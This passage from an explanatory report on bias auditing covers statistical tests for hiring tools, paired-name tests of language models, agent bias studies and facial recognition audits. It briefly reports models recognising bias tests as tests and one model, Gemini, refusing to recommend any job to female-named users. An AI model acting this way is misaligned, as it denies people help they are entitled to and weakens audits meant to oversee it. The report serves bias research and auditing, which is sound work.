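| z | 2.15 | 1.52 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.58 to 0.99 | 0.52 to 1.11 |

In the full example, the interval just excludes 1, which agrees with the z-test, but it also extends far above 0.8. The auditor therefore has evidence of some disparity but can't be confident that the underlying ratio is below four-fifths. People could easily misread the results as proof that it is, because the observed ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is significant.

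*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) addresses this by testing whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance set in advance. The auditor calculates a lower bound on the disparity and certifies a violation if that bound is above the tolerance. In the full example, a simpler calculation on the same principle gives the auditor 95% confidence that the gap in selection rates is at least 3 percentage points. If the tolerance is 5 points, the auditor has shown a disparity but cannot certify a violation.

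Tang and colleagues also propose more sensitive tests for early warnings. These tests miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms near the tolerance. A regulator considering a fine has reason to prefer the stricter test, while an employer deciding whether to examine a tool more closely may prefer an early warning.

### Testing for equality

The data from the halved audit are compatible with equal treatment, but also with a tool that recommends Black applicants at little more than half the white rate. An employer could truthfully announce that the audit found no statistically significant disparity, but that would not be evidence of equality. Huang and Hooker argue that a significance test can never supply positive evidence of fairness, because failing to find a violation is different from showing compliance. Relying on significance tests also rewards employers for keeping few records,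 since a smaller sample is less likely to show a significant disparity.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the disparity is at least as large as some margin. The tool passes only if the data show that the disparity is smaller. Huang and Hooker borrow the method from drug regulation, where companies use it to show that two products work in the same way. They suggest basing the margin on the four-fifths rule, which would require the ratio to lie between 0.8 and its reciprocal, 1.25.

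The auditor then calculates a 90% confidence interval, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the range. The tool passes if the whole interval lies inside the range and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass.

Both versions of the example get that last verdict. The 90% interval is 0.61 to 0.95 for the full audit and 0.55 to 1.05 for the halved one. The halved audit would not have passed even if the tool had recommended both groups at the same rate. With 100 of 200 white applicants and 25 of 50 Black applicants recommended, the interval would have been 0.77 to 1.30. The same rates with 400 white and 100 Black applicants would give 0.83 to 1.20, which passes.

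Real audits rarely find exactly equal rates, so a fair tool needs more data than this to be likely to pass. If the true rate is 50% in both groups, a tool with 400 white and 100 Black applicants has about a 27% chance of passing. To raise that to 80%, the auditor would need around 860 white and 215 Black applicants. Many employers will not have that many applicants for one job, and would have to admit that they don't know whether their tool is within the margin.

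Whether a tool passes also depends on the margin chosen. With enough data, a tool that recommends 50% of white applicants and 41% of Black applicants would pass, because the ratio of the two rates is 0.82. Anyone who finds that gap unacceptable would need a narrower margin, which would require still more data.

### Cut-off scores

Many tools produce a score, and someone turns it into a yes or no by choosing a cut-off. Following pymetrics's own practice, Bommasani and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Some pymetrics clients divided the recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and others used five tiers. Suppose the tool in the example highly recommends 80 of the 400 white applicants and 8 of the 100 Black applicants. The rates are 20% and 8%, a ratio of 0.4. If the employer interviews only the top tier, the ratio of 0.76 for all recommended applicants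 doesn't measure the disparity in who gets an interview.

For tools that give scores, an auditor can compare the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York* call this share the scoring rate. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, showed that it can miss disparities at other cut-offs. In one of their constructed examples, two groups both have an average score of 50, but one group's scores are clustered near the average and the other's are spread out. If the standard deviations are 6 and 14, half of each group scores above the median of 50, so the ratio of their scoring rates is 1. At a cut-off of 60, only 5% of the clustered group pass, compared with 24% of the spread-out group, a ratio of 0.20. At a cut-off of 40, the rates are 95% and 76%, which puts the spread-out group at a disadvantage.

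They then examined scores from 10 models that a recruitment company had used on 77,460 candidates. The company's cut-off was 50 out of 100. They compared the two measures by gender and by ethnicity for each model, making 20 comparisons. In 4 of these, a group fell below 0.8 on one measure but not the other.

| Model and group | Ratio of average scores | Ratio of rates above the median | Ratio of rates at the cut-off of 50 |
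|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black candidates | 0.862 | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Model 2, Asian candidates | 0.931 | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| Model 3, candidates of two or more ethnicities | 0.893 | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| Model 5, candidates of two or more ethnicities | 0.903 | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The disagreement for model 1 is trivial, because the two ratios fall just either side of 0.8. For the other three models, the ratios differ by about a tenth. Comparing average scores would not have flagged any of these cases. Filippi and colleagues recommend using the real cut-off if the auditor knows it, and otherwise checking the whole range of possible cut-offs. For Black candidates in model 3, the ratio reached 0.8 at only a third of the possible cut-offs.

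Even with a fixed cut-off, the ratio depends on whether the auditor counts acceptances or rejections. In the original example, the tool rejects 50% of white applicants and 62% of Black applicants. Dividing the lower rejection rate by the higher gives 0.81, which looks better than the 0.76 for acceptance rates, although the decisions are the same. The difference in rates is 12 percentage points either way, which is one reason to report it alongside the ratio.

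### Time windows and comparison groups

Suppose the 500 applicants applied over a year, and the results for each six months matched the halved example. An auditor who reports every six months would find no significant disparity in either report, but an auditor who reports once a year would find one.

A longer window can also combine periods that should be separate. Suppose the tool recommended half of the white applicants throughout the year, but 14 of 50 Black applicants before an update in July and 24 of 50 after it. The impact ratio was 0.56 before the update and 0.96 after it, but the annual figure is 0.76. A reader of the annual audit might demand a repair that the supplier had already made. If the two halves were reversed, the annual figure would understate a new problem.

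The result also depends on the comparison group, which under the four-fifths rule is the group with the highest selection rate, however small it is. If the example also included 10 Asian applicants and the tool recommended 7 of them, their 70% rate would be the highest. The impact ratio for Black applicants would then fall from 0.76 to 0.54, and the ratio for white applicants would fall to 0.71. According to the law firm Seyfarth, New York lets auditors leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they explain why. Leaving out the Asian applicants here would restore the original figures.

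An auditor could instead compare each group with the overall selection rate, as Tang and colleagues do in one example. In the original data, this would reduce the gap for Black applicants from 12 points to 9.6, because the overall rate includes them.

*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) describes audits that also use US census data to show clients how representative their hires are. In the example, Black people are 20% of the applicants and 16% of those recommended. If they are 12% of the local population, a census comparison makes them look over-represented, even though the tool recommends them less often than white applicants. The comparison is more useful for checking whether an employer's adverts reach everyone, which an audit of applicants cannot do.

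### Reporting, repairing and re-testing

A finished audit supports a statement about the specific records, cut-off and groups it examined. For the full example, the auditor might write that in 2025, among applicants for this job who stated their race, version 3 of the tool recommended 50% of the 400 white applicants and 38% of the 100 Black applicants at a cut-off of 50. This gives an impact ratio of 0.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.58 to 0.99. The auditor could not conclude from these figures that the tool is biased, or from better figures that it is fair, because they don't cover other jobs or later versions and don't explain the gap.

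They also don't identify which rejected applicants the tool treated unfairly. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes following up with a method closer to a paired-input test. It replaces each person's protected characteristics and known proxies with those of the favoured group, then scores the person again. On public census data, the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest included 55% of the people whose rejection that change would have reversed. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Barach's definition of a harmed person is very close to what the method calculates. But the ranking could help a reviewer with limited time decide where to start.

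Galdon Clavell expects AI auditors, unlike financial auditors, to propose fixes and check whether the developers make them. The auditor writes an internal report on the problems and fixes, then a public report that describes the method and proposes when and how to repeat the audit.

Repeat audits have the same shortage of data. Suppose the supplier changes the tool, and the following year the tool recommends 200 of 400 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. The impact ratio has risen to 0.9 and z is 0.89, so the tool no longer triggers either test. But the rise from 38 to 45 Black applicants recommended could easily be due to chance, since comparing the two years gives a z of only about 1. The 90% interval for the new ratio is 0.74 to 1.10, so the tool would still not pass the equivalence test. The supplier would learn more by running both versions on the same applicants, provided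 it then checked the new version on applicants whose records it had not used to design the repair.

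## How are language models tested for racial and gender bias?

An outcome audit depends on records of real applicants, but an employer may have too few or refuse to share them. Researchers who test a language model can instead invent applicants, or take real applications and change the names. Most use a paired-input test, in which the inputs differ only in the signal of race or gender. Economists used a version of this test on human employers long before it was applied to language models.

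### From employers to language models

In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious CVs, some with names common among white Americans and others with names common among Black Americans. The CVs with white names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026).

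Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a much larger version in 2022, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) report in *Before a Human Reads the Name* that distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues put the gap at 1.6 points when comparing applications only within the same employer and occupation.

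Language models are easier to test than employers. An employer who received the same CV twice under different names might notice, so economists often have to send similar but not identical CVs. A model has no memory of one request when it answers a separate one, so a researcher can submit exactly the same CV under both names, thousands of times.

### Designing the test

The researcher first chooses the base cases, which can be real or invented. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, including transcripts of video interviews. Gao and colleagues invented candidate profiles for 6,006 real entry-level job adverts. Some candidates should be borderline. If every CV is excellent, a model may pass them all whatever the name, and the test will find no gap even if the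 model would favour one group in a close decision.

Auditors then choose the names. One name per group is too few, because a model may associate "Emily" or "Lakisha" with something unrelated to race. Gaebler and colleagues drew names from North Carolina's voter records and kept the 20 pairs of first and last names that most strongly signalled each combination of race and gender. They changed pronouns and titles to match.

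The model also has to infer the intended race or gender from the signal. When Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases. Keita and colleagues got less even results from a similar check, even though their CVs mentioned group affiliations as well as names. The models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the white versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Comparing "Black" and "white" CVs in that experiment was therefore closer to comparing applicants with and without a marked race.

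When an audit compares Black and white names, everything else in the applications has to stay the same, which is easy to get wrong. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether rewording their instructions changed the results. The rewording seemed to shift the results against Black applicants by 0.32, but the researchers then noticed that the Black and white names in this part of the experiment had been on different applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect was 0.01.

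Finally, the researcher repeats the requests, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Developers can reduce this variation by setting the model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that this does not guarantee identical answers. The researcher can also submit some CVs twice under the same name to see how often the result changes anyway.

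### A worked example

Suppose a model passes or fails each of 500 CVs twice, once under a name common among white people and once under a name common among Black people.

| | Passes under the second name | Fails under the second name |
|---|---|---|
| Passes under the first name | 300 | 40 |
| Fails under the first name | 22 | 138 |

The pass rate is 68% under the first name and 64.4% under the second, a net gap of (40 − 22) / 500, or 3.6 percentage points.

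To check whether chance could explain this, researchers can use McNemar's test. It ignores the 438 CVs that got the same result under both names, since they say nothing about which name did better. If neither name had an advantage, the other 62 should split roughly evenly. Write b for the number that pass only under the first name and c for the number that pass only under the second. Then:

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 18² / 62 = 324 / 62 ≈ 5.2

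If there were no real difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the gap is statistically significant. Gao and colleagues use a slightly stricter version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 289 / 62, or about 4.7, still above the threshold.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive because it compares the same applicants, and differences between applicants cause much of the uncertainty in an outcome audit. If the two pass rates had come from separate groups of 500 people, the z-test for an outcome audit would give a z of only about 1.2, well short of significance.

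The gap is statistically significant but not necessarily large. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 6.7 percentage points, and the impact ratio is 0.95, well above four-fifths. The gap in Boston and Chicago was slightly smaller in points but far more serious, because only about 6.5% of the CVs with Black names received a callback, giving an impact ratio of about 0.67.

The result differed between the two names for 62 CVs (12.4%), much more than the net gap of 18. Some of these differences may come from the model's ordinary inconsistency, which should favour each name about equally often. Inconsistency can therefore explain many of the 62 differences, but not easily the 40–22 split.

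Repeating requests helps to average out this inconsistency, but it does not add applicants. If the researcher submitted every pair ten times and the model always gave the same answers, the counts would become 400 and 220 and the statistic would rise to 52, even though the repeats added no information. Gao and colleagues had a milder version of this problem because each advert in their experiment had four pairs of profiles, so they calculated confidence intervals that treat each advert, with all its pairs, as one unit.

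### The first audits

Alex Tamkin and colleagues ran one of the first tests of this kind in 2023. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes how they had a language model write short scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit. They signalled race and gender through names and pronouns or stated them outright. The results favoured women and minorities, according to Vohra and Ravikiran. Telling the model not to let such characteristics influence its decision largely removed the difference.

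Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington got the opposite result in 2024. According to Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*, they gave three models more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions. These were embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can find the CVs closest to a job description. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, reports that the models favoured white names over Black names in 85% of tests, with the strongest bias against Black men. Keita and colleagues report that the models favoured female names in only 11.1% of cases. Both percentages measure how often the models favoured a group, not by how much.

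Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Each model rated every application from 1 to 5 under eight identities, combining four races with two genders. Women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored moderately higher than white ones, although the racial gaps were smaller in Mistral's models. To check whether GPT-3.5 was taking account of the Texas district's racial diversity, the researchers replaced the district's name with that of a mostly white one in West Virginia, and the pattern remained.

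Other early work found bias against minorities. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarises one experiment in which models gave less favourable advice about people whose names suggested they were women or from a racial minority, and the least favourable about Black women. In another, models that wrote hiring emails favoured white applicants over Hispanic ones. These experiments used different models and tasks, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other, but they rule out any general claim that language models favour white people or men.

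### Tests since 2025

Gao and colleagues ran the same test on 14 models. Each model read 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white, and answered "yes" or "no" to offering each person a phone interview. For 13 of the models, they also compared men and women. The table shows six of them, with gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Race | Gender |
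|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No significant gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37 in favour of Black names | No significant gap |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No significant gap | No significant gap |

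GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the 14 models, was the only one to favour white names. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, for a small Llama model. Even for GPT-3.5-turbo, the name changed the answer in only 5.8% of pairs, favouring the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times.

The models in this experiment were given little more about each job than its title, employer and location, and had to answer with a single word. Karvonen and Marks tested whether adding realistic detail changes the result. They began with simple prompts like those in earlier studies, including an instruction not to discriminate. With these prompts, the four open models they tested, whose internal workings are available to researchers, showed racial gaps of less than 2 points. They then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers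 page. Mistral Small's gap, one of the four, grew from about 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. With the same details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

The effect was hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked these last three models to explain their reasoning before answering. It returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, although they used an older Claude model for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points. Removing the language about diversity on Meta's careers page, one possible cause of the gaps, made little difference.

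Comparing a model's decisions can reveal bias that an auditor would miss by reading its explanations. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and none of the model's explanations mentioned either.

Models that favour women in one task may favour men in another. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 CVs, in versions for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior one. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini as an ordinary recruiter, the gap was $899. Racial differences were less consistent than gender differences.

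Part of this gap comes from other wording that the researchers changed along with gender. They described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic", because real CVs and references often follow that pattern. An employer might pay a "technical lead" more than a "people manager" regardless of gender. The researchers therefore ran a further test on 300 CVs in which only the name, title and pronouns differed. Three of the four models tested still gave men higher estimates in the role of an ordinary recruiter, but only one did in the role of a senior recruiter. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the original gap.

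Vohra and Ravikiran found no clear bias. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, asking them to judge job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. Each model rated every case from 1 to 5, gave it a yes or no, and ranked it against three others. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after a correction for multiple testing. Black names had a small advantage of 0.047 points in the ratings, but it was too uncertain to count as evidence of bias.

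Ranking otherwise identical applications side by side was useless as a test because the models tied them every time, whether the applicants differed in race or only in something irrelevant, such as a hobby. When asked what such a request was for, the models usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore hid the comparison by mixing applications of different quality. In these rankings, being listed first raised an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race or gender they measured.

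The experiment included an equivalence test to check whether the lack of a finding was informative. In hiring, the test ruled out a ranking penalty as large as one that an earlier study had reported for requests for charitable aid. In lending and triage, the results were too uncertain to rule out a penalty that large. The experiment used only 12 basic profiles in each field, so it provides less evidence about unusual applications than the number of requests might suggest.

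### Can the model judge a CV at all?

A model that gives every applicant 7 out of 10 will pass any paired test, because changing the name never changes the score. Webster calls this an "Illusion of Neutrality" and argues that auditors should test competence as well as fairness.

Webster's audit of eight widely used AI platforms ran two experiments. The first compared matched fictitious CVs and found biases that varied with the job and the combination of race and gender. The second tested the platforms on CVs that didn't fit the job and CVs with manipulated keywords. Several models that had seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience, so an employer who chose one of them for its fairness would get poor hiring decisions about all candidates.

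An auditor can guard against this by including some CVs that the model should clearly reject. In the worked example, the model passed between 64% and 68% of CVs and rejected the rest, but the table does not show whether it passed the right ones.

### What does a name signal?

A well-run paired test shows that changing the signal changed the output for those cases and that prompt. It is less clear that the model responded to race, because a name also conveys education, income and citizenship, as Keita and colleagues point out. A name can hint at age too, since first names go in and out of fashion. If a model rates an applicant with a distinctively Black name lower, it may be responding to the social class the name suggests. The applicant loses the interview either way, but the cause matters to anyone trying to fix the model.

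Researchers can partly separate these explanations by choosing names that people associate with different races but similar incomes. They can also signal race without names. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the CVs and added membership of an alumni network, either from a historically Black institution (Howard University or Morehouse College) or from a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black institutions.

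Colleges differ in prestige as well as racial makeup, so prestige could have explained the gap between them. But the researchers had also used a separate set of made-up cases to identify the patterns inside the open models that correspond to race and gender. Neutralising those patterns reduced the gap, which suggests that the models were responding at least partly to race.

The size and even the direction of the measured bias can depend on which signal of identity a test uses. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites work by Tonneau and colleagues, who found across 14.8 million prompts that different signals for the same group had only partly overlapping effects. A test that uses only distinctively Black names provides little evidence about how a model treats the many Black applicants whose names don't suggest their race.

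### From test cases to real applicants

Real applicants differ in more than their names, so a paired test cannot show how they will fare. Suppose a Black-sounding name alone raises the pass rate by 3 percentage points, but the model also penalizes employment gaps, which lowers Black applicants' pass rate by 8 points relative to white applicants because more of them have such gaps. The paired test would correctly show a 3-point advantage for Black applicants, and an outcome audit would correctly show a 5-point disadvantage.

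Gaebler and colleagues make a similar point about tools that remove names and pronouns before reading an application. A test that changed only the name would correctly find no effect, but the tool could still respond to other signs of race in the text. When the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender from the Texas applications, the differences in outcomes between the real groups changed relatively little. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text.

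The University of Washington (2025) reported an experiment in which 528 people chose job candidates with help from a simulated language model and tended to mirror its biases. A biased recommendation can therefore affect who gets hired even if a person makes the final choice.

### Accents and dialects

The way people write or speak can also signal their background. Language models can associate different English dialects with different stereotypes, according to Dalhousie University's *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). Some models now take speech directly as input, so researchers can play them the same words in different voices. This comparison is less exact than changing a name on a CV, because the recordings may also differ in pitch, speed and sound quality.

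*VIBE* (2026) tested models on real recordings from two collections of accented speech. In the second collection, which had 24 speakers, accent made the most difference when the models gave advice (an average score of 8.25 on the study's measure of bias) and the least when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). An auditor who tested only the hiring task would have found much less bias.

Accent seems to matter less in multiple-choice questions. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reports results for American, British and Indian speakers of both sexes. In one set of English results for the Voxtral speech models, accuracy ranged from 78.75% to 80.5% across speakers, a difference of 1.75 points. Reversing the order of the answer options lowered accuracy for the American woman's voice by 4.75 points.

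A multiple-choice test can show only whether the model chose the right answer. A person with an Eastern European accent who asks for advice could get a correct answer that is shorter or less useful than someone else's, and a researcher has to assess the reply itself to detect this.

### Scoring open-ended text

Researchers usually turn a model's text into numbers before they compare groups. They may count words from a list, sort the replies into categories, or ask people or another model to rate them. They can then use much the same statistics as for pass-or-fail results. Suppose a model writes two references for each of 200 employees, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. Words such as "decisive" appear only in the man's version for 50 employees and only in the woman's for 30. McNemar's statistic is 20² / 80, or 5, so the difference is statistically significant. But this result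 depends on which words the researcher counted, and another researcher might leave out "confident" or include "ambitious".

Keita and colleagues used published word lists to score the short recommendations that their models wrote from CVs. The recommendations for women had more adjectives suggesting warmth and fewer suggesting agency, such as decisiveness. Rather than stereotyping, the models were mostly repeating the CVs, in which the researchers had described the women as empathetic and the men as decisive. When the researchers left out those words, the difference shrank sharply.

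Researchers make similar choices when they sort replies into categories. Webster describes an experiment by Gelling and colleagues, who asked four models to recommend jobs and sorted the answers by type of work. The models recommended practical, administrative and investigative jobs more often to men, and social and enterprising jobs more often to women. One of the models, Gemini, refused to recommend any job to someone with a female name. Dropping these refusals as missing data would remove what may be the most important result for that model.

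Ratings also depend on what the rater looks for. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) had another language model judge spoken-language models' replies to people with different accents. The judge rated the replies equally respectful in 88% of comparisons, but its helpfulness ratings differed. For one model, the average helpfulness scores for Southern British and Eastern European accents differed by 0.59 points. When the judge instead chose the best and worst replies from a group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream US English. Because a language model judge may share the biases it is used to detect, the researchers also asked 18 people to rank replies as a check on its decisions.

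Some researchers look for biased statements directly. The University of Washington (2024) reported on a system for detecting subtle bias in conversations about race and caste. Seven of the eight models tested produced significant amounts of biased text, particularly about caste. These conversations have no single correct reply to compare against, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers defined bias.

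### Tests of AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks for people such as booking travel or shopping, may make many small decisions based on assumptions about the user. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, looked for such assumptions in everyday activities taken from an official US survey of how people spend their time. They had GPT-5.4 write a scenario for each activity, with two reasonable choices, and then choose in the role of different people, 20 for each race, gender identity or political group. The researchers measured the gap between the groups most and least likely to choose an option.

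Groups of characters differed significantly in 506 collected cases. In one, every non-binary character made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. Across 20 scenarios, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, less often than white, Black and Asian characters did, by 39.9% to 57.4%.

The 506 cases in the atlas do not show how common such differences are, because the researchers were searching for them. They started with 804 combinations of an activity and a characteristic, and could replace a scenario up to three times if it showed no significant gap. With four attempts at the 5% level, up to about 19% of the combinations, or roughly 150, would show a significant gap by chance even if there were no real differences, far fewer than the 506 found. When the researchers ran 306 of the cases on two other models, the groups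 came out in the same order more than 90% of the time.

This makes chance an unlikely explanation for most of the cases, but it doesn't show where the bias comes from. Each of the 20 characters in a group had a name, background, personality and preferences written by a language model. If that model made the non-binary characters more private, all three tested models might choose privacy for them as a result. A paired CV test, by contrast, keeps the person's background the same and changes only the signal. The characters also stated their identity, while a real agent may have to infer the user's.

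Alexander and colleagues then asked 500 US adults which cases most needed review. Given the same pair of cases, two people chose the same one 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that this made women seem scared of anyone at the door, while another thought it was what a woman would do. Some participants dismissed a disparity because it matched a stereotype they believed.

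## What have error-rate tests of facial recognition shown?

Facial recognition is easier to check for errors than a hiring tool, whose auditor rarely knows which rejected applicants would have done the job well. An auditor who took the test photographs knows which ones show the same person, and can therefore count the system's mistakes as well as its decisions and compare them by race and gender. These tests have revealed large disparities, but their size depends heavily on how similar the user requires two faces to be for the system to count them as a match.

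### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known early test, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), examined software that labels a face as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru first looked at two collections of photographs that researchers used to study faces. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one collection and 86.2% of the other, so a product could do badly on darker skin and still get a high overall score. Buolamwini and Gebru then built a more balanced collection, with photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They classified each person by skin type and ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

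All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's product mislabelled about 6% of faces overall, but 20.8% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Face++ had an error rate below 1% for both darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, so a test that compared only men would have shown almost no difference by skin type.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* in 2019. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, two companies not named in the first audit.

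| Company | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

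The companies named in the first audit improved a great deal, while Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, had error rates similar to those in the first audit. This suggests that publicity helped, although nobody had measured Amazon's or Kairos's earlier rates. The follow-up used the same photographs as the first audit, so some of the improvement might not carry over to other faces.

### The Bridges ruling

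Police use facial recognition to identify people, not to guess their gender, so their software needs a different test. In live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by and compare their faces with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police's use of it in court and won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020 (*Bridges v South Wales Police*). Among other failings, the court found that the force had breached the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work affects equality.

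The court found that the force had never taken reasonable steps to learn whether the software was biased, either by testing it or by having it tested independently. It did not find that the software was biased. The manufacturer had kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges thought that might be understandable, but it did not release the force from its own duty. An officer checked each match before acting on it, but the court did not consider this enough, since people also make mistakes when they identify faces.

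The force had records of its alerts, but the system almost immediately deleted the data of everyone who walked past without triggering one. Without that data, nobody could calculate an error rate. For example, if a camera wrongly flags 10 of the 1,000 women and 10 of the 3,000 men who walk past, the counts are equal, but the women are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

### The 2023 tests of live facial recognition

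The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police later had the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, test the NeoFace software that both forces used. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports that 405 volunteers, a mix of police cadets and extras from acting agencies, walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff in July and August 2022. The laboratory then ran the video against about 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of men and women from Asian, Black and white groups. It used far more photographs than a real watchlist contains so that there would be enough errors to compare.

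The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold. At the default threshold of 0.6, it recognised volunteers on the watchlist 89% of the time. For a more realistic watchlist of 10,000 people, Mansfield estimated one false alert for every 6,000 passers-by who were not on it.

The table shows how many volunteers had at least one false match at each threshold with the original face-detection settings. With those settings, the recognition rate at a threshold of 0.6 was 85%.

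| Threshold | Correct recognition | Asian volunteers (98) | Black volunteers (111) | White volunteers (170) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched a fifth of the Black volunteers, compared with 8% of the Asian volunteers and under 2% of the white ones. Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where possible, and judged the software "equitable" at those thresholds.

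That judgment is open to question. One of the laboratory's criteria counts a system as equitable if the difference between groups is not statistically significant, but as Huang and Hooker argue about such tests in general, failing to find a disparity does not show equality. With the improved settings that gave 89% recognition, seven volunteers had a false match at 0.6, four of them Asian and three Black. Mansfield did not consider the imbalance significant. Yet if the software had been equally likely to mismatch anyone in the three groups, the chance that none of the seven was white would have been only about 1.5%. This comparison is weaker evidence because it was chosen after seeing the data, but the results hardly support a claim that the software is unbiased.

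The result for missed matches was also borderline. The software recognised Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time, with a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The test included only 60 Black women.

Police and campaigners drew different conclusions from these results. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* emphasises that some settings produce no significant difference between groups. Big Brother Watch (2023), a campaign group, replied that the software has significant race and sex biases, which police can mitigate through their choice of settings. Both statements are consistent with the table. The Metropolitan Police cited the study before the Notting Hill Carnival. Briefly's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* reports that the leader of an earlier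 independent review of police facial recognition rejected the claim that the study showed bias-free use.

### One algorithm at five thresholds

Police also search for suspects after a crime by comparing an image from CCTV or a phone with photographs of people they have arrested. For this retrospective use, Mansfield reported that NeoFace put the right person at the top of the list every time, for every group. But this figure covered only searches for people who were in the database, and when the person isn't there, every candidate the system returns is wrong.

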